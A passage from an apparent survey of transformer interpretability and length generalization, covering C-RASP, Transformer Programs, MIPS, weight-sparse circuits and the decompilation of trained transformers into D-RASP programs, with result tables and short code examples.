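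Their experiments with ordinary gradient descent showed the same pattern on three families of tasks, tested at five times the training length. Tasks that need a larger transformer to express them also needed more and longer examples. The size of the network being trained made little difference. The theory predicts these trends but not the actual numbers, because its constants are enormous at normal numerical precision.

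### Reasoning in steps

Language models routinely write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. With enough steps, transformers can in principle simulate any computer program. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, show that most of this gain disappears if the model must also generalize to longer chains. If the vocabulary is finite and C-RASP, with its position tests, can express every step of the chain, then the tasks such chains can solve all belong to TC⁰. This class of problems for circuits of fixed depth also contains everything transformers can compute without a chain of thought.

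Copying text with repetitions and finding the most recent value of something that has changed several times cause the failures, and both had already failed in simpler tasks. Kraus and colleagues get around the first with "signposts", unique tokens attached to each position, much like the marker letters for addition. For the second, the model writes down changes instead of values. If a memory cell starts at 0 and the chain records three changes from 0 to 1 and two changes back, the cell must now hold 1, so the model can compare two counts instead of finding the latest entry. With both devices and an unlimited supply of signposts, the idealized learner can learn to simulate any computation, in a chain whose length is proportional to the running time.

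For parity, their chain alternates between "even" and "odd" until it has one more entry than the input has 1s, and the last entry is the answer. For 1101, the model writes even, odd, even, odd. Transformers trained on inputs of up to 30 tokens generalized robustly to 60 with this format but failed with a naive one. When the task was to track the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements, signposts alone helped up to about 1.7 times the training length, and signposts together with recorded changes did better. Kraus and colleagues report the best three of seven random starts, chosen partly by performance on longer inputs, so the results show what training can find but may not be typical.

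### What success on longer inputs leaves open

Length tests can miss a shortcut when the longer inputs are hardly more difficult. For example, addition models that wrote the sum in the usual order passed on long random numbers but failed on numbers of the same length with long carry chains. Shaw and colleagues' parity networks had a similar weakness, failing only when a string had more 1s than the training strings did. To detect a shortcut, an experimenter has to guess what it might be and make the test inputs longer in the respect that would expose it.

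Even a perfect test would not identify the program a network has learned, since a network can sort correctly at any length either by ranking the tokens or by counting each symbol. Zhou and colleagues report some evidence that their counting models follow the expected procedure. To identify the program in other networks, researchers have to examine the internals, for example by decompiling a network that generalizes.

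Real networks also match a program only over a limited range of input lengths. According to Yang and colleagues, accuracy in experiments always declines at some length, even when the network is large enough to express the exact solution. A network that is right up to 150 tokens and wrong at 1,000 may be running an imprecise version of a general program, or a different procedure that works only on shorter inputs.

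A failure is just as hard to interpret. A network may run a clean program at the lengths it was trained on and fail on longer inputs only because its position vectors for the extra positions are poor. Results also vary randomly between models. Some of Zhou and colleagues' parity models with a scratchpad generalized perfectly after training on strings of up to 30 bits, while others with the same architecture and training lengths did not. A theory that predicts which tasks models usually generalize on is therefore not enough to establish what a particular trained model has learned.

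Bounded parity is an exception to the C-RASP prediction because transformers generalize poorly on it even though it has a program. The program's size may be the reason. At the lengths they tested, Huang and colleagues found no exception of the opposite kind, where a transformer generalizes reliably on a task that provably has no program, such as copying arbitrary strings without markers. However, transformers have learned to classify strings by conditions on the squares of counts, which C-RASP without position tests cannot express, so a task without a C-RASP program may still be learnable.

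## Networks constrained to be readable programs

Researchers can find out which program a network has learned by constraining the network before training, so that whatever solution gradient descent finds can be written out as a program. Friedman and colleagues designed such a network, the Transformer Program. Their method reverses Tracr by training the weights and then converting them into Python code.

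### How a Transformer Program works

A Transformer Program stores every variable in its own dimensions of the residual stream, as Tracr does. The stream starts with two variables, the token and its position, each one-hot encoded with *k* possible values. Every head and every MLP adds one new variable without overwriting the existing ones. The network for the induction task has *k* = 10 and two layers with one head each, so its stream ends with four variables in 40 dimensions.

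Each head has three gates and a predicate matrix. The gates are one-hot vectors that choose which variable supplies the queries, which supplies the keys and which supplies the values. The predicate matrix is a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each query value and a column for each key value. It resembles the truth table that Tracr copies into a head, except that each row contains exactly one 1, so each query value matches a single key value. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that the gates define, the matches between positions are

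$$S = x\,W_Q\,W_{\text{predicate}}\,(x\,W_K)^{\top}$$

The heads use hard attention, so each position copies the value from one matching position. If several positions match, the head attends to the closest, and if none match, it attends to the first token.

A head that copies from one position can't count, so Friedman and his co-authors added numerical heads, which sum a number over all matching positions. Summing a variable that is 1 everywhere gives RASP's `selector_width`. Each MLP reads two variables and writes one. Since its inputs have finitely many values, a lookup table describes it completely. For two categorical variables, the table has 64 entries when *k* is 8. After the last layer, a linear classifier with real-valued weights uses all the variables to score each possible output, and the network returns the output with the highest score.

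Gradient descent changes weights in small steps, but a gate can only switch from one variable to another. During training, the network therefore uses a mixture of all the options. Each option *i* has a trainable score $\phi_i$ and gets the weight

$$p_i = \frac{e^{(\phi_i + g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\phi_j + g_j)/\tau}}$$

where $g_i$ is random noise that makes training try out different options, and τ is the temperature. Suppose two options have scores of 2 and 1. Without noise, the first gets 58% of the weight at a temperature of 3 and practically all of it at 0.01. Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the data, then fixed every choice at its highest-scoring option. A script then writes each head and MLP as a Python function. This last conversion is exact, but replacing mixtures with single choices just before it can change the network's outputs.

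On the induction task, the best of five training runs made no errors on new sequences, and its two heads form the expected program. The first head records the previous token at each position, except that it links the last position to the first instead of the second-to-last. This is harmless because no later position can read that record. The success is encouraging but not very surprising, since a network with two heads and no MLPs has little room for any other solution.

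### Accuracy on algorithms and on text

Friedman and colleagues then trained Transformer Programs on small versions of the tasks Weiss and colleagues had used, with sequences of up to 16 tokens for the Dyck languages and up to 8 for the rest. They scored the networks by the number of correct tokens. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) repeated the experiment with more network sizes and also counted how many answers were completely correct. The table gives the best networks' scores in per cent.

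| Task | Tokens, Friedman and colleagues | Tokens, Lee and colleagues | Whole answers, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.79 | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Histogram | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Double histogram | 98.40 | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 100 | 100 |
| Most frequent | 75.69 | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.30 | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Dyck-2 | 99.09 | 99.35 | 95.75 |

Five of the seven tasks exceed 99% in the original experiment. On "most frequent", a network gets about five in six tokens right but produces a fully correct list less than one time in six. The whole-list figure is much more informative about whether training found an algorithm for this task.

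Standard transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most tasks, and the gap widened as the vocabulary and maximum length grew. When Friedman and colleagues raised both to 16, the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the worst case. Transformer Programs did better only on the histogram tasks, perhaps because they have counting built in.

The constraint did little harm to performance on ordinary text. One task was to mark the names of people, organizations, places and other entities in news sentences. The Transformer Program reached an F1 score of 76.1 (F1 penalizes both missed names and false alarms, and its maximum is 100), compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for a baseline that gives each word its most common label. Apart from ready-made word vectors, the standard transformer had learned from only about 14,000 sentences, so it is not comparable to a modern language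 model. The code shows where some of the gain over the baseline comes from. For example, one attention head copies information about the previous word, and if that word is a preposition such as "at", the label "place" becomes more likely.

Good accuracy on classifying whole texts is weak evidence that a network composes operations, because single words carry most of the information. On movie reviews, the Transformer Program was right 77.9% of the time, but a method that ignores word order reached 77.8%. The Transformer Program clearly beat that method only on classifying questions by topic, with 85.6% against 74.8%. The standard transformer reached 88.6% on that task.

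### What the learned code looks like

Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program with two layers and four heads per layer. It gets more than 99% of tokens right and takes about 300 lines of Python, excluding the classifier weights. One of its heads looks for a 1 if the output position is near the start and for a 4 if it is further along. When it finds the digit, it raises the score for writing that digit there. This is a statistical clue about where digits usually end up in short sorted strings. The program adds up many such clues, some of them brittle, and never computes each token's rank.

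Some parts of the learned programs resemble what a person would write. In a program for Dyck-2, a first-layer head copies the previous token, and an MLP then checks whether an opening bracket is directly followed by a closing bracket of the wrong type. A second-layer head passes any such violation on to later positions. The program composes these three steps, though together they catch only one kind of error.

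The programs are also long because their language has no arithmetic. "Attend to the previous position" takes one line in RASP, but a predicate matrix has to list a key position for every query position. The best program for reverse has 713 lines even after automatic pruning. Because a predicate matrix lists positions only up to the maximum length, tests on longer inputs cannot show whether training produced a general procedure.

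Readable code helped Lee and colleagues find and explain an error that sampled tests had missed. One histogram program had a perfect score, but on seven copies of the digit 4 it answered 6 instead of 7 at every position. The code showed that the program counted seven correctly but could not output a 7, because no training example had required one. Lee and colleagues added examples with higher counts and retrained five networks of the same size. All five were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs.

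Even then, this completely correct program for the easiest task chose its answer by a weighted vote among several quantities, one of which was the right answer. On the same input, the classifier's weights for the count of 7 favoured the answer 6. The program also added the counts at the seven positions to get 49, and the weights for that sum changed the answer to 7.

The two "most frequent" programs that Lee and colleagues studied each have 96 heads and MLPs and more than 2,000 lines. On the input 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, one program returned 4 4 1 instead of the correct answer, 4 3 1, because a correct count of the 4s lowered the score for 3 more than the score for 4. Lee and colleagues could explain individual errors like this one, but they did not recover the full algorithm.

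Friedman and colleagues had already doubted whether longer programs are easier to understand than ordinary networks. They suggested reading the code for complex tasks as a collection of features that each make sense separately, rather than as one algorithm. Their doubt is justified, because although exact code lets a researcher inspect every intermediate value and test the program exhaustively, an explanation in terms of composed primitives also has to be short, and these programs usually aren't.

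### Is the search at fault, or the language?

Training might miss the short program because the search fails to find it or because the network cannot express it. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the search, and tested this on the reverse task with 16 symbols and up to 16 tokens. A version of Weiss and colleagues' two-layer program solves this task, using an MLP between its two heads to compute which position to copy. Friedman and colleagues set some parts of the network to this solution before training, left the others random, and trained three networks in each condition.

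| Parts left random (besides the MLP's contents and the classifier) | Accuracy in three runs (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| which variables the MLP reads | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| first head's predicate | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
| first head's gates | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| second head's predicate | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |
| second head's gates | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |
| everything | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |

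The network can represent the solution, and training can complete it if the attention is mostly in place. One wrong gate usually ruins the result, since a head that fetches the right position is useful only if the earlier steps compute that position. Weiss and colleagues' ordinary two-layer transformers learned to reverse much longer sequences almost perfectly, so the discrete choices seem to make the search hard.

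*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* supports the same conclusion. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) trained networks with hard attention and a finite set of states to run standard algorithms on graphs. When trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes with the correct state supplied after every step, the networks scored perfectly on graphs of 1,600 nodes. The researchers could also check every possible state transition and so guarantee correctness at any size. They then trained networks on breadth-first search, which explores a graph in order of distance from a starting node, using only the final answers. No network reached a perfect score. The best ones used their *k* states to label the first *k* distances and failed beyond that, although two states for nodes and two for connections are enough for a general solution.

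For some tasks, however, the restrictions of the language also contribute to the poor results. The rank-based sorting program selects all smaller tokens, but a predicate matrix allows only one key value per query value, so Friedman and colleagues concede that "less than" is difficult to express. Their networks cannot directly copy the two-layer, one-head RASP program for sorting. The sorting program that Lee and colleagues wrote for the restricted architecture needs three layers and a numerical head for every symbol. Their program for "most frequent" needs only two layers but relies on a lookup table with roughly $N^V$ entries for sequences of length *N* and *V* symbols, or about 260,000 entries for eight positions and six symbols. An MLP that reads two variables cannot hold such a table, so the poor results on this task do not show that training missed a solution the network could represent.

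Lee and colleagues also measured how much accuracy networks lose as their choices become discrete. In one run on addition, the network got 90.5% of whole answers right while it was still using mixtures, but the program extracted at that point got only 14.16% right. After training continued until the choices were discrete, the final score was 56.12%. On double histogram, after changes to the training data, all five networks passed 99.89% during training, but their final programs scored between 32% and 100%. The networks had found good solutions that depended on the mixtures, and no nearby program was equivalent to those solutions.

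### Attempts to reduce the cost

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) changes both the search and the language. Its training method gradually replaces softmax with sparsemax as the temperature falls. Sparsemax is a similar function that can give options a weight of exactly zero. Each categorical head can also blend its yes-or-no predicate with a graded score for every pair of values, and numerical heads get information about position.

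They report higher accuracy than Transformer Programs on "most frequent" (80.8% against 76.4%) and double histogram (91.8% against 66.8%). Their F1 score on named-entity recognition was slightly lower (75.1 against 75.8). The programs were also shorter, most of all on question classification, where length fell from 5,520 to 827 lines. However, they count each active rule or operation as a line, so these lengths are not comparable with Friedman and colleagues' line counts.

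The accuracy gains are also uncertain. Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.4% on double histogram with the original method, so the baseline in this comparison was unusually weak. When Lee and colleagues trained their own version of the new method on "most frequent", it averaged 65.0% of tokens correct over five runs, against 81.8% for the original method. Their version may differ in details that matter, but a robust improvement should hold despite such differences.

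Graded scores also make the programs less readable. Friedman and colleagues had considered them and pointed out that the code must then rank all key values for each query value, instead of naming one match. They had also tried predicates with several matches per row, which would make "less than" easy. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the programs became harder to understand.

### Formulas instead of lookup tables

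A lookup table lists the output for every input, but it makes any pattern in its entries hard to see. For example, a table for the larger of two numbers needs an entry for every pair, even though a short formula covers them all. Symbolic regression, which searches for a simple formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs, can recover such patterns from a trained network.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, a method that turns recurrent networks into Python programs. MIPS looks for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing what it computes. Next, it checks whether the network's hidden states, the vectors it carries from one step to the next, form a regular pattern. Suppose the states lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 along a line. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the states are 0.2 plus 1.5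 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, and MIPS treats them as those integers. Symbolic regression then looks for formulas that update the integers and produce the output, and MIPS inserts these formulas into a Python loop.

MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that the language model GPT-4 Turbo could not solve from examples. In a network trained to add binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the current output digit and the carry. The network had learned the method taught in school, although nothing in its architecture prescribed a carry. Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that their networks failed to learn, so for the other 30 tasks, a network worked but MIPS could not turn it into a correct program.

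Transformers are harder for this method because superposition mixes their variables. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Discrete Transformer to prevent this, building on Friedman and colleagues' design. Each variable in its residual stream is a single number. Each attention head picks the current position or an earlier one and copies a number from it unchanged. All calculation happens in many small MLPs, each of which normally reads two numbers and writes one. The final output is a weighted sum of the variables.

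After training, the researchers check whether each head follows one of two patterns, a fixed distance back or the largest or smallest value in a recent window. They fit a formula to each small MLP, then work backwards from the output and substitute each formula for its variable. For a task that asks whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the code contains unhelpful constants such as 3.57 and −0.41, but it simplifies to

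$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2\,x_t\,x_{t-1}$$

This gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones.

In the published results, programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer scored perfectly on 20 of 24 integer tasks, and those from MIPS on 21. Both methods failed on dividing by 3, a simulated magnetic field and balanced parentheses. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous values, such as a damped oscillator. MIPS is unsuitable for these because it needs integers or bits. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rule their formula search could not express, so the scores measure how often the methods recover rules that the search was known to be able to express.

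Their most interesting experiments change the architecture and keep the task. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally calculates

$$\max(x_t, x_{t-1}) = x_{t-1} + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - x_{t-1})$$

in an MLP. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, a head learned to point at the larger number and copy it. In a task that simulates a spring, the network usually learned the rule $y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$. The researchers then hid the last two outputs from it, and it learned $y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$. The second rule follows from the first by substituting the same rule for $y_{t-1}$, so the two are equivalent.

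The extracted program thus depends on the architecture as well as the task. This is useful for someone who wants a particular kind of formula, but finding an MLP-based maximum in a Discrete Transformer gives little reason to expect one in an ordinary transformer. The design also makes the model less expressive, because a head that reads one number at a time cannot average over a whole sequence. Tasks that combine information from many positions may therefore need more layers as inputs get longer.

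### Sparse weights

The weakest constraint in this line of work is weight sparsity, which prescribes no operations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on Python code at OpenAI and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections cannot easily spread a variable over many dimensions, so sparsity encourages the model to keep variables separate.

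Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, and for each task they removed as much of the network as possible. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall prediction error. The model still performed the task when they replaced everything outside a circuit with its average value, but performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit.

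The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has just nine connections. An early MLP computes two variables: whether a token is a quotation mark, and whether it is a double or a single one. A later head uses the first as its key and the second as its value. In RASP, the head would be

```
quotes  = select(is_quote, 1, ==)
closing = aggregate(quotes, quote_type)
```

Another circuit tracks whether the variable `current` is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigns its value, and a later head finds that place by matching the name. The induction program has the same two-step structure.

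The circuit for nested lists averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and the model closes two brackets instead of one if the average is high enough. Compiled transformers use the same averaging step to count, but RASP would use an MLP to compare the average with a threshold, while this model uses a second attention head.

If this reading is correct, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because the average falls as the list grows. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but 0.05 among 40, which is less than the 0.1 for one bracket among 10. The sparse model did make this error, as did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list also caused the sparse model to err in the expected direction.

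These three circuits are the best cases, chosen by Gao and colleagues because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day of work. Circuits for more complex tasks still contain neurons with several roles. The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

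A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability. At a given model size, sparser weights make the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

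### What constrained training can show about ordinary training

A Transformer Program consists of known primitives because its designers allowed nothing else. Being able to translate it into code is therefore not evidence about ordinary networks. Only results that could have turned out differently can be such evidence.

Nobody knows how to write a good RASP program for recognizing names in news text, but training produced one that was more accurate than a small standard transformer. This result extends the claim about what compositions of known primitives can express to a modest natural-language task. It doesn't show whether the standard transformer does anything similar.

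Training could have picked short programs for sorting and counting, but it mostly produced weighted collections of clues. This counts against the idea that gradient descent naturally arrives at the programs people write, even when the right parts are available. The evidence is limited because these networks were trained using noisy mixtures with a falling temperature, which differs from ordinary training and may explain why they relied on clues.

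The addition network that fell from 90.5% to 14.16% is more informative. It had the primitives available, and training increasingly pushed it to use them one at a time, but while it could still blend them, its best solution depended on blending. An ordinary transformer never has to stop blending operations, so its solution may have no close equivalent in a language of all-or-nothing choices, even if that language contains another program for the same task.

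Weight sparsity gives the best evidence in favour of composition. Gao and colleagues did not require their models to match, copy or average in separate steps, but the circuits they examined do. They also tried to connect sparse and dense models by training a sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's variable for quotation mark type from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

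These tests suggest that the dense model contains some of the same variables as the sparse model, but they do not show that it combines them in the same way. Its circuits are about 16 times larger than the sparse model's at the same performance. It could run the same short programs in a more scattered form, or it could rely on many additional clues that sparsity discourages a model from using.

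## Extracting programs from ordinarily trained transformers

To find out whether an ordinary, dense model runs a short program, a researcher has to recover the program from weights that training could arrange in any way. One approach is to train a second network to translate weights into code. Huang and colleagues' 2026 work on decompilation instead rewrites the weights as an equivalent program, which is usually enormous, and then removes all the parts the model doesn't need.

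### Networks that translate weights into code

Tracr compiles programs into matching weights, so it can supply as much training data as needed for a model that translates weights back into programs. Baker (2023, *Inverse Tracr*) and Thurnherr and Riesen (2024, *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*) generated hundreds of thousands of random RASP programs, compiled them and trained a transformer to predict the code from the weights. Langosco and colleagues (2024) pursued the same aim in *Towards Meta-Models for Automated Interpretability*.

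Thurnherr and Riesen's generator starts with `tokens` and `indices` and applies random operations to the variables it has so far. It then combines these variables until one is left, which becomes the output. The resulting 533,000 programs have 5 to 12 lines each. The decoder receives each weight matrix as one long vector, labelled with the matrix's shape, place and role, and writes the program token by token. On 1,000 new programs, it reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its outputs computed the same function as the original. In one mismatch, one program took the absolute value of a count and the other replaced negative counts with zero, which gives the same result because counts are never negative.

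The 73% probably overstates how well the decoder recovers the steps of a computation. In a sample of 10,000 of the random programs, about 60% computed the same function as at least one other program, although only about 5% had the same code as another. Baker also found that random programs often return the same output for every input, and a decoder can get such a function right with almost any code.

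Baker then turned to weights that look more like those of ordinary networks. "Compressed" networks keep Tracr's weights but compress the residual stream to half its size, using the method of Lindner and colleagues. "Natural" networks start from random weights, and training adjusts all of them until the output of every layer resembles that of a compiled network.

| Weights | Tokens correct | Programs with over 90% of tokens correct | Whole programs correct |
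|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 73.0% | 13.3% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 66.4% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Natural | 60.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Baker considers the 60% impressive, but the decoder almost never recovered a whole program. Some tokens are probably easy to guess without looking at the weights, since every line has five slots and the unused ones hold a filler. The decoder had the most trouble with elementwise operations, because Tracr merges several of them into one MLP. Part of the decline from compiled to natural networks may come from the smaller training set, which had 71,000 examples instead of 900,000.

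Even perfect recovery from the natural networks would be weak evidence that programs can be recovered from ordinarily trained ones, because ordinary training prescribes only the final answer, not the output of every layer. Thurnherr and Riesen did not expect their decoder to work on trained weights, which are dense and unstructured where Tracr's are sparse. Bau Lab's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* also points out that neurons can swap places without changing what a network does, so a huge number of weight settings correspond to the same program. Thurnherr and Riesen's decoder is also about a thousand times larger than the networks it decodes.

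A more basic problem is that a learned decoder writes code for any weights, including those of a network that runs no short program. If the code's outputs differ from the network's, either the decoder made a mistake or there was no short program to find, and comparing outputs cannot show which.

### A dialect with graded attention

Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a program that reproduces the network's behaviour and measuring how much each simplification costs. They write it in Decompiled RASP, or D-RASP, which keeps RASP's basic operations but replaces all-or-nothing selectors with real-valued scores. If *q* and *k* are the variables that supply queries and keys, and *A* is any matrix, then

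$$\alpha(i,j) = q(i)^{\top} A\, k(j)$$

is the selector's score for position *j* at position *i*. For one-hot variables, this is simply the entry of *A* in the row of the query's value and the column of the key's value. Tracr's truth tables are the special case in which every entry is either 0 or 100. A selector can also depend on the key alone. `aggregate` adds up one or more selectors, applies causal softmax to the sum and averages a variable with the resulting weights. A final operation, `project`, multiplies a variable by a matrix to give each possible output token a score.

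With these changes, the language can describe a head that spreads its attention unevenly. It also becomes very permissive, because *A* can hold any pattern.

Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted version of D-RASP is equivalent to C-RASP, the counting dialect used to predict length generalization. The restricted programs use no position numbers, round every computed value to a fixed precision, and have only −∞ or logarithms of positive fractions as matrix entries. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score, and $e^{\log r} = r$, so every attention weight is a ratio of fractions. A C-RASP program can then compute a rounded average by comparing weighted counts.

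### Rewriting the weights

The translation works because the residual stream is a sum. Before the first layer, the stream at position *i* is $E\,t_i + P\,p_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ are the one-hot codes of the token and the position, and *E* and *P* are the learned embedding tables. With query matrix *Q* and key matrix *K*, a first-layer head computes the score

$$(E\,t_i + P\,p_i)^{\top} Q^{\top} K\, (E\,t_j + P\,p_j)$$

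Multiplying this out gives four terms, and each one is a D-RASP selector:

| Query | Key | Matrix | A rule it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| token | token | $E^{\top}Q^{\top}K E$ | attend to equal letters |
| token | position | $E^{\top}Q^{\top}K P$ | from a separator, attend to the first position |
| position | token | $P^{\top}Q^{\top}K E$ | from late positions, attend to the start token |
| position | position | $P^{\top}Q^{\top}K P$ | attend to the previous position |

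For an alphabet of 26 letters, the first matrix is 26 by 26, whether the network's stream has 16 dimensions or 256. A researcher can read from this matrix how strongly an "a" attends to a "b" without knowing where the network stores either letter. This avoids the problem of superposition, at least for variables that come directly from tokens and positions. Earlier translations of transformers into logic need a formula for every dimension of the stream, and single dimensions usually have no clear meaning.

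The head's output becomes two `aggregate` lines, one that averages the token codes and one that averages the position codes. The MLP becomes an elementwise operation that reads all the variables so far, and every variable gets a `project` line. A network with one layer and one head turns into 13 lines. In deeper networks, each layer expands in the same way, using all the variables from earlier layers.

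The translation is exact only if layer normalization is linear, which it normally isn't, because the number it divides by varies with the input. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace this number:

$$\frac{x-\bar x}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (x-\bar x)\,\gamma' + \beta$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, ε prevents division by zero, and the other symbols are learned constants. Huang and colleagues cite Baroni and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned pretrained language models to meet this condition with little loss of performance.

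Under this assumption, they prove that every transformer with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has an exactly equivalent D-RASP program that can be computed from its weights. Like Yang and Chiang's translation into counting logic, this translation also works for random weights, so any evidence that a trained network composes known primitives has to come from how much its program shrinks.

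### From sixteen million lines to three

The exact program grows exponentially with depth. In a network with four heads per layer, each variable produces four more, one for every head that averages it. The MLP then doubles the total, because the method is designed to give it a separate output for every input. The number of variables rises tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. In the fourth layer, each of the four heads has a selector for every pair of the 2,000 existing variables, for a total of 16 million selectors. The complete program has 16,201,616 lines.

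Huang and colleagues shrink it by causal intervention. They attach a trainable gate to every connection in the network. A closed gate replaces the signal with a learned constant, so no information about the input gets through. Training then adjusts the gates and constants to minimize

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{pruned}) + \lambda \cdot (\text{expected number of open gates})$$

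The first term measures how much the pruned network's output probabilities differ from the original's. Larger values of λ give shorter but less faithful programs, and the researchers try many values.

The first round of pruning cuts connections between whole heads and MLPs, which removes every path through those connections at once, so all sixteen million lines are never written out. The second round separates the remaining connections into individual paths and, where possible, replaces each MLP with several smaller ones that read one variable each. The third round prunes individual selectors.

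Next, the method tries to replace the remaining learned parts with primitives from a library. The selector primitives include "key equals query", "key is one before query", every second or third position, and equal weight everywhere. The MLP primitives include leaving the input unchanged and "hardening" it, which puts a 1 at the largest entry and 0 elsewhere. The method accepts a primitive if the program still agrees well enough with the network. If a matrix matches no primitive, the method trains it a little further to make its entries zero or whole numbers. If an MLP matches no primitive, the researchers work out what it does from examples of its inputs and outputs.

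Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every scored position. Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if some program reaches 90% match accuracy, and they report the shortest such program.

For the task of finding the most frequent letter, they translated a one-layer network into 56 lines and a four-layer network into the 16,201,616. Both shrank to equivalent programs of three lines:

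```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits     = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

With no selectors, every position gets equal weight, so `a1` holds each token's share of the input. In "obro", the share of "o" is twice that of "b" or "r". The second line uses the letters' shares as output scores and ignores the marker tokens.

### Which networks the method could decompile

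Huang and colleagues trained small transformers with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they tried many settings and kept the network that generalized best to longer inputs. They then ran the decompiler on inputs of all lengths up to 150. In this table, a network counts as generalizing if it was right on at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens.

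| Kind of task | Generalizes | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | no | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | no | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, addition and copying strings that use only two symbols. Zhou and colleagues had singled out the same three tasks as lacking a short program. For some algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues also examined networks of other sizes and checkpoints saved during training. Across all 31 networks and checkpoints, the method succeeded on exactly those that generalized. This pattern is more informative than the totals because it also holds between networks trained on the same task.

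Only six of the nine programs extracted for formal languages compose attention with anything, so the count of nine is less impressive than it looks. The other three never move information between positions. The program for the language of strings that contain only 1s is a constant, and the other two each use one line to map the current token to the tokens that may follow it.

### Three extracted programs

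The best case is a network with two layers and one head in each, trained to copy strings in which no token repeats. Apart from special rules for marker tokens and a constant that favours the end marker, its program is

```
s1     = select(k=pos, q=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1     = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2     = select(k=a1, q=token, op=(k==q))
a2     = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
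```

If the input is 7 3 9 and the network has just output 7, the program finds the position whose recorded previous token is 7 and copies the 3 from there. This is the induction program that Zhou and colleagues had proposed for the task. Every operation in it matched a library primitive, and its output was the same as the network's on 94% of inputs.

The program for sorting is not one that the earlier experiments had found. Given 10 15 4 9, the network writes 4 9 10 15 one number at a time, so at each step it only has to find the next larger number:

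```
s1     = select(k=token, q=token, op=A)
a1     = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
```

The entries of *A* are largest where the key is slightly larger than the query, and they decrease from there. So after the model writes 4, the head gives 9 more weight than 10 or 15, and the elementwise operation turns this mixture into a clear choice of 9. After 15, there is no larger number, so the head spreads its attention widely, and the elementwise operation turns this into the end marker. The separator attends to the smallest number, so the list starts with that number.

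Neither of the program's two main steps, the selector and the elementwise operation, matched a primitive. The task uses 150 different numbers, so *A* has about 22,500 entries, and the program fits in four lines only because a person can describe the pattern in those entries in a sentence. Simplification reduced the program's match accuracy from 95% to 90%.

A third network had to determine which symbols may come next in a string of brackets with one type of bracket, nested at most four deep. Its program averages all the tokens so far with equal weight and passes the result to one elementwise operation. After "(()", a quarter of the tokens are the start token, half are opening brackets and a quarter are closing brackets. The depth is the difference between the two bracket shares divided by the share of the start token:

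$$\frac{2/4 - 1/4}{1/4} = 1$$

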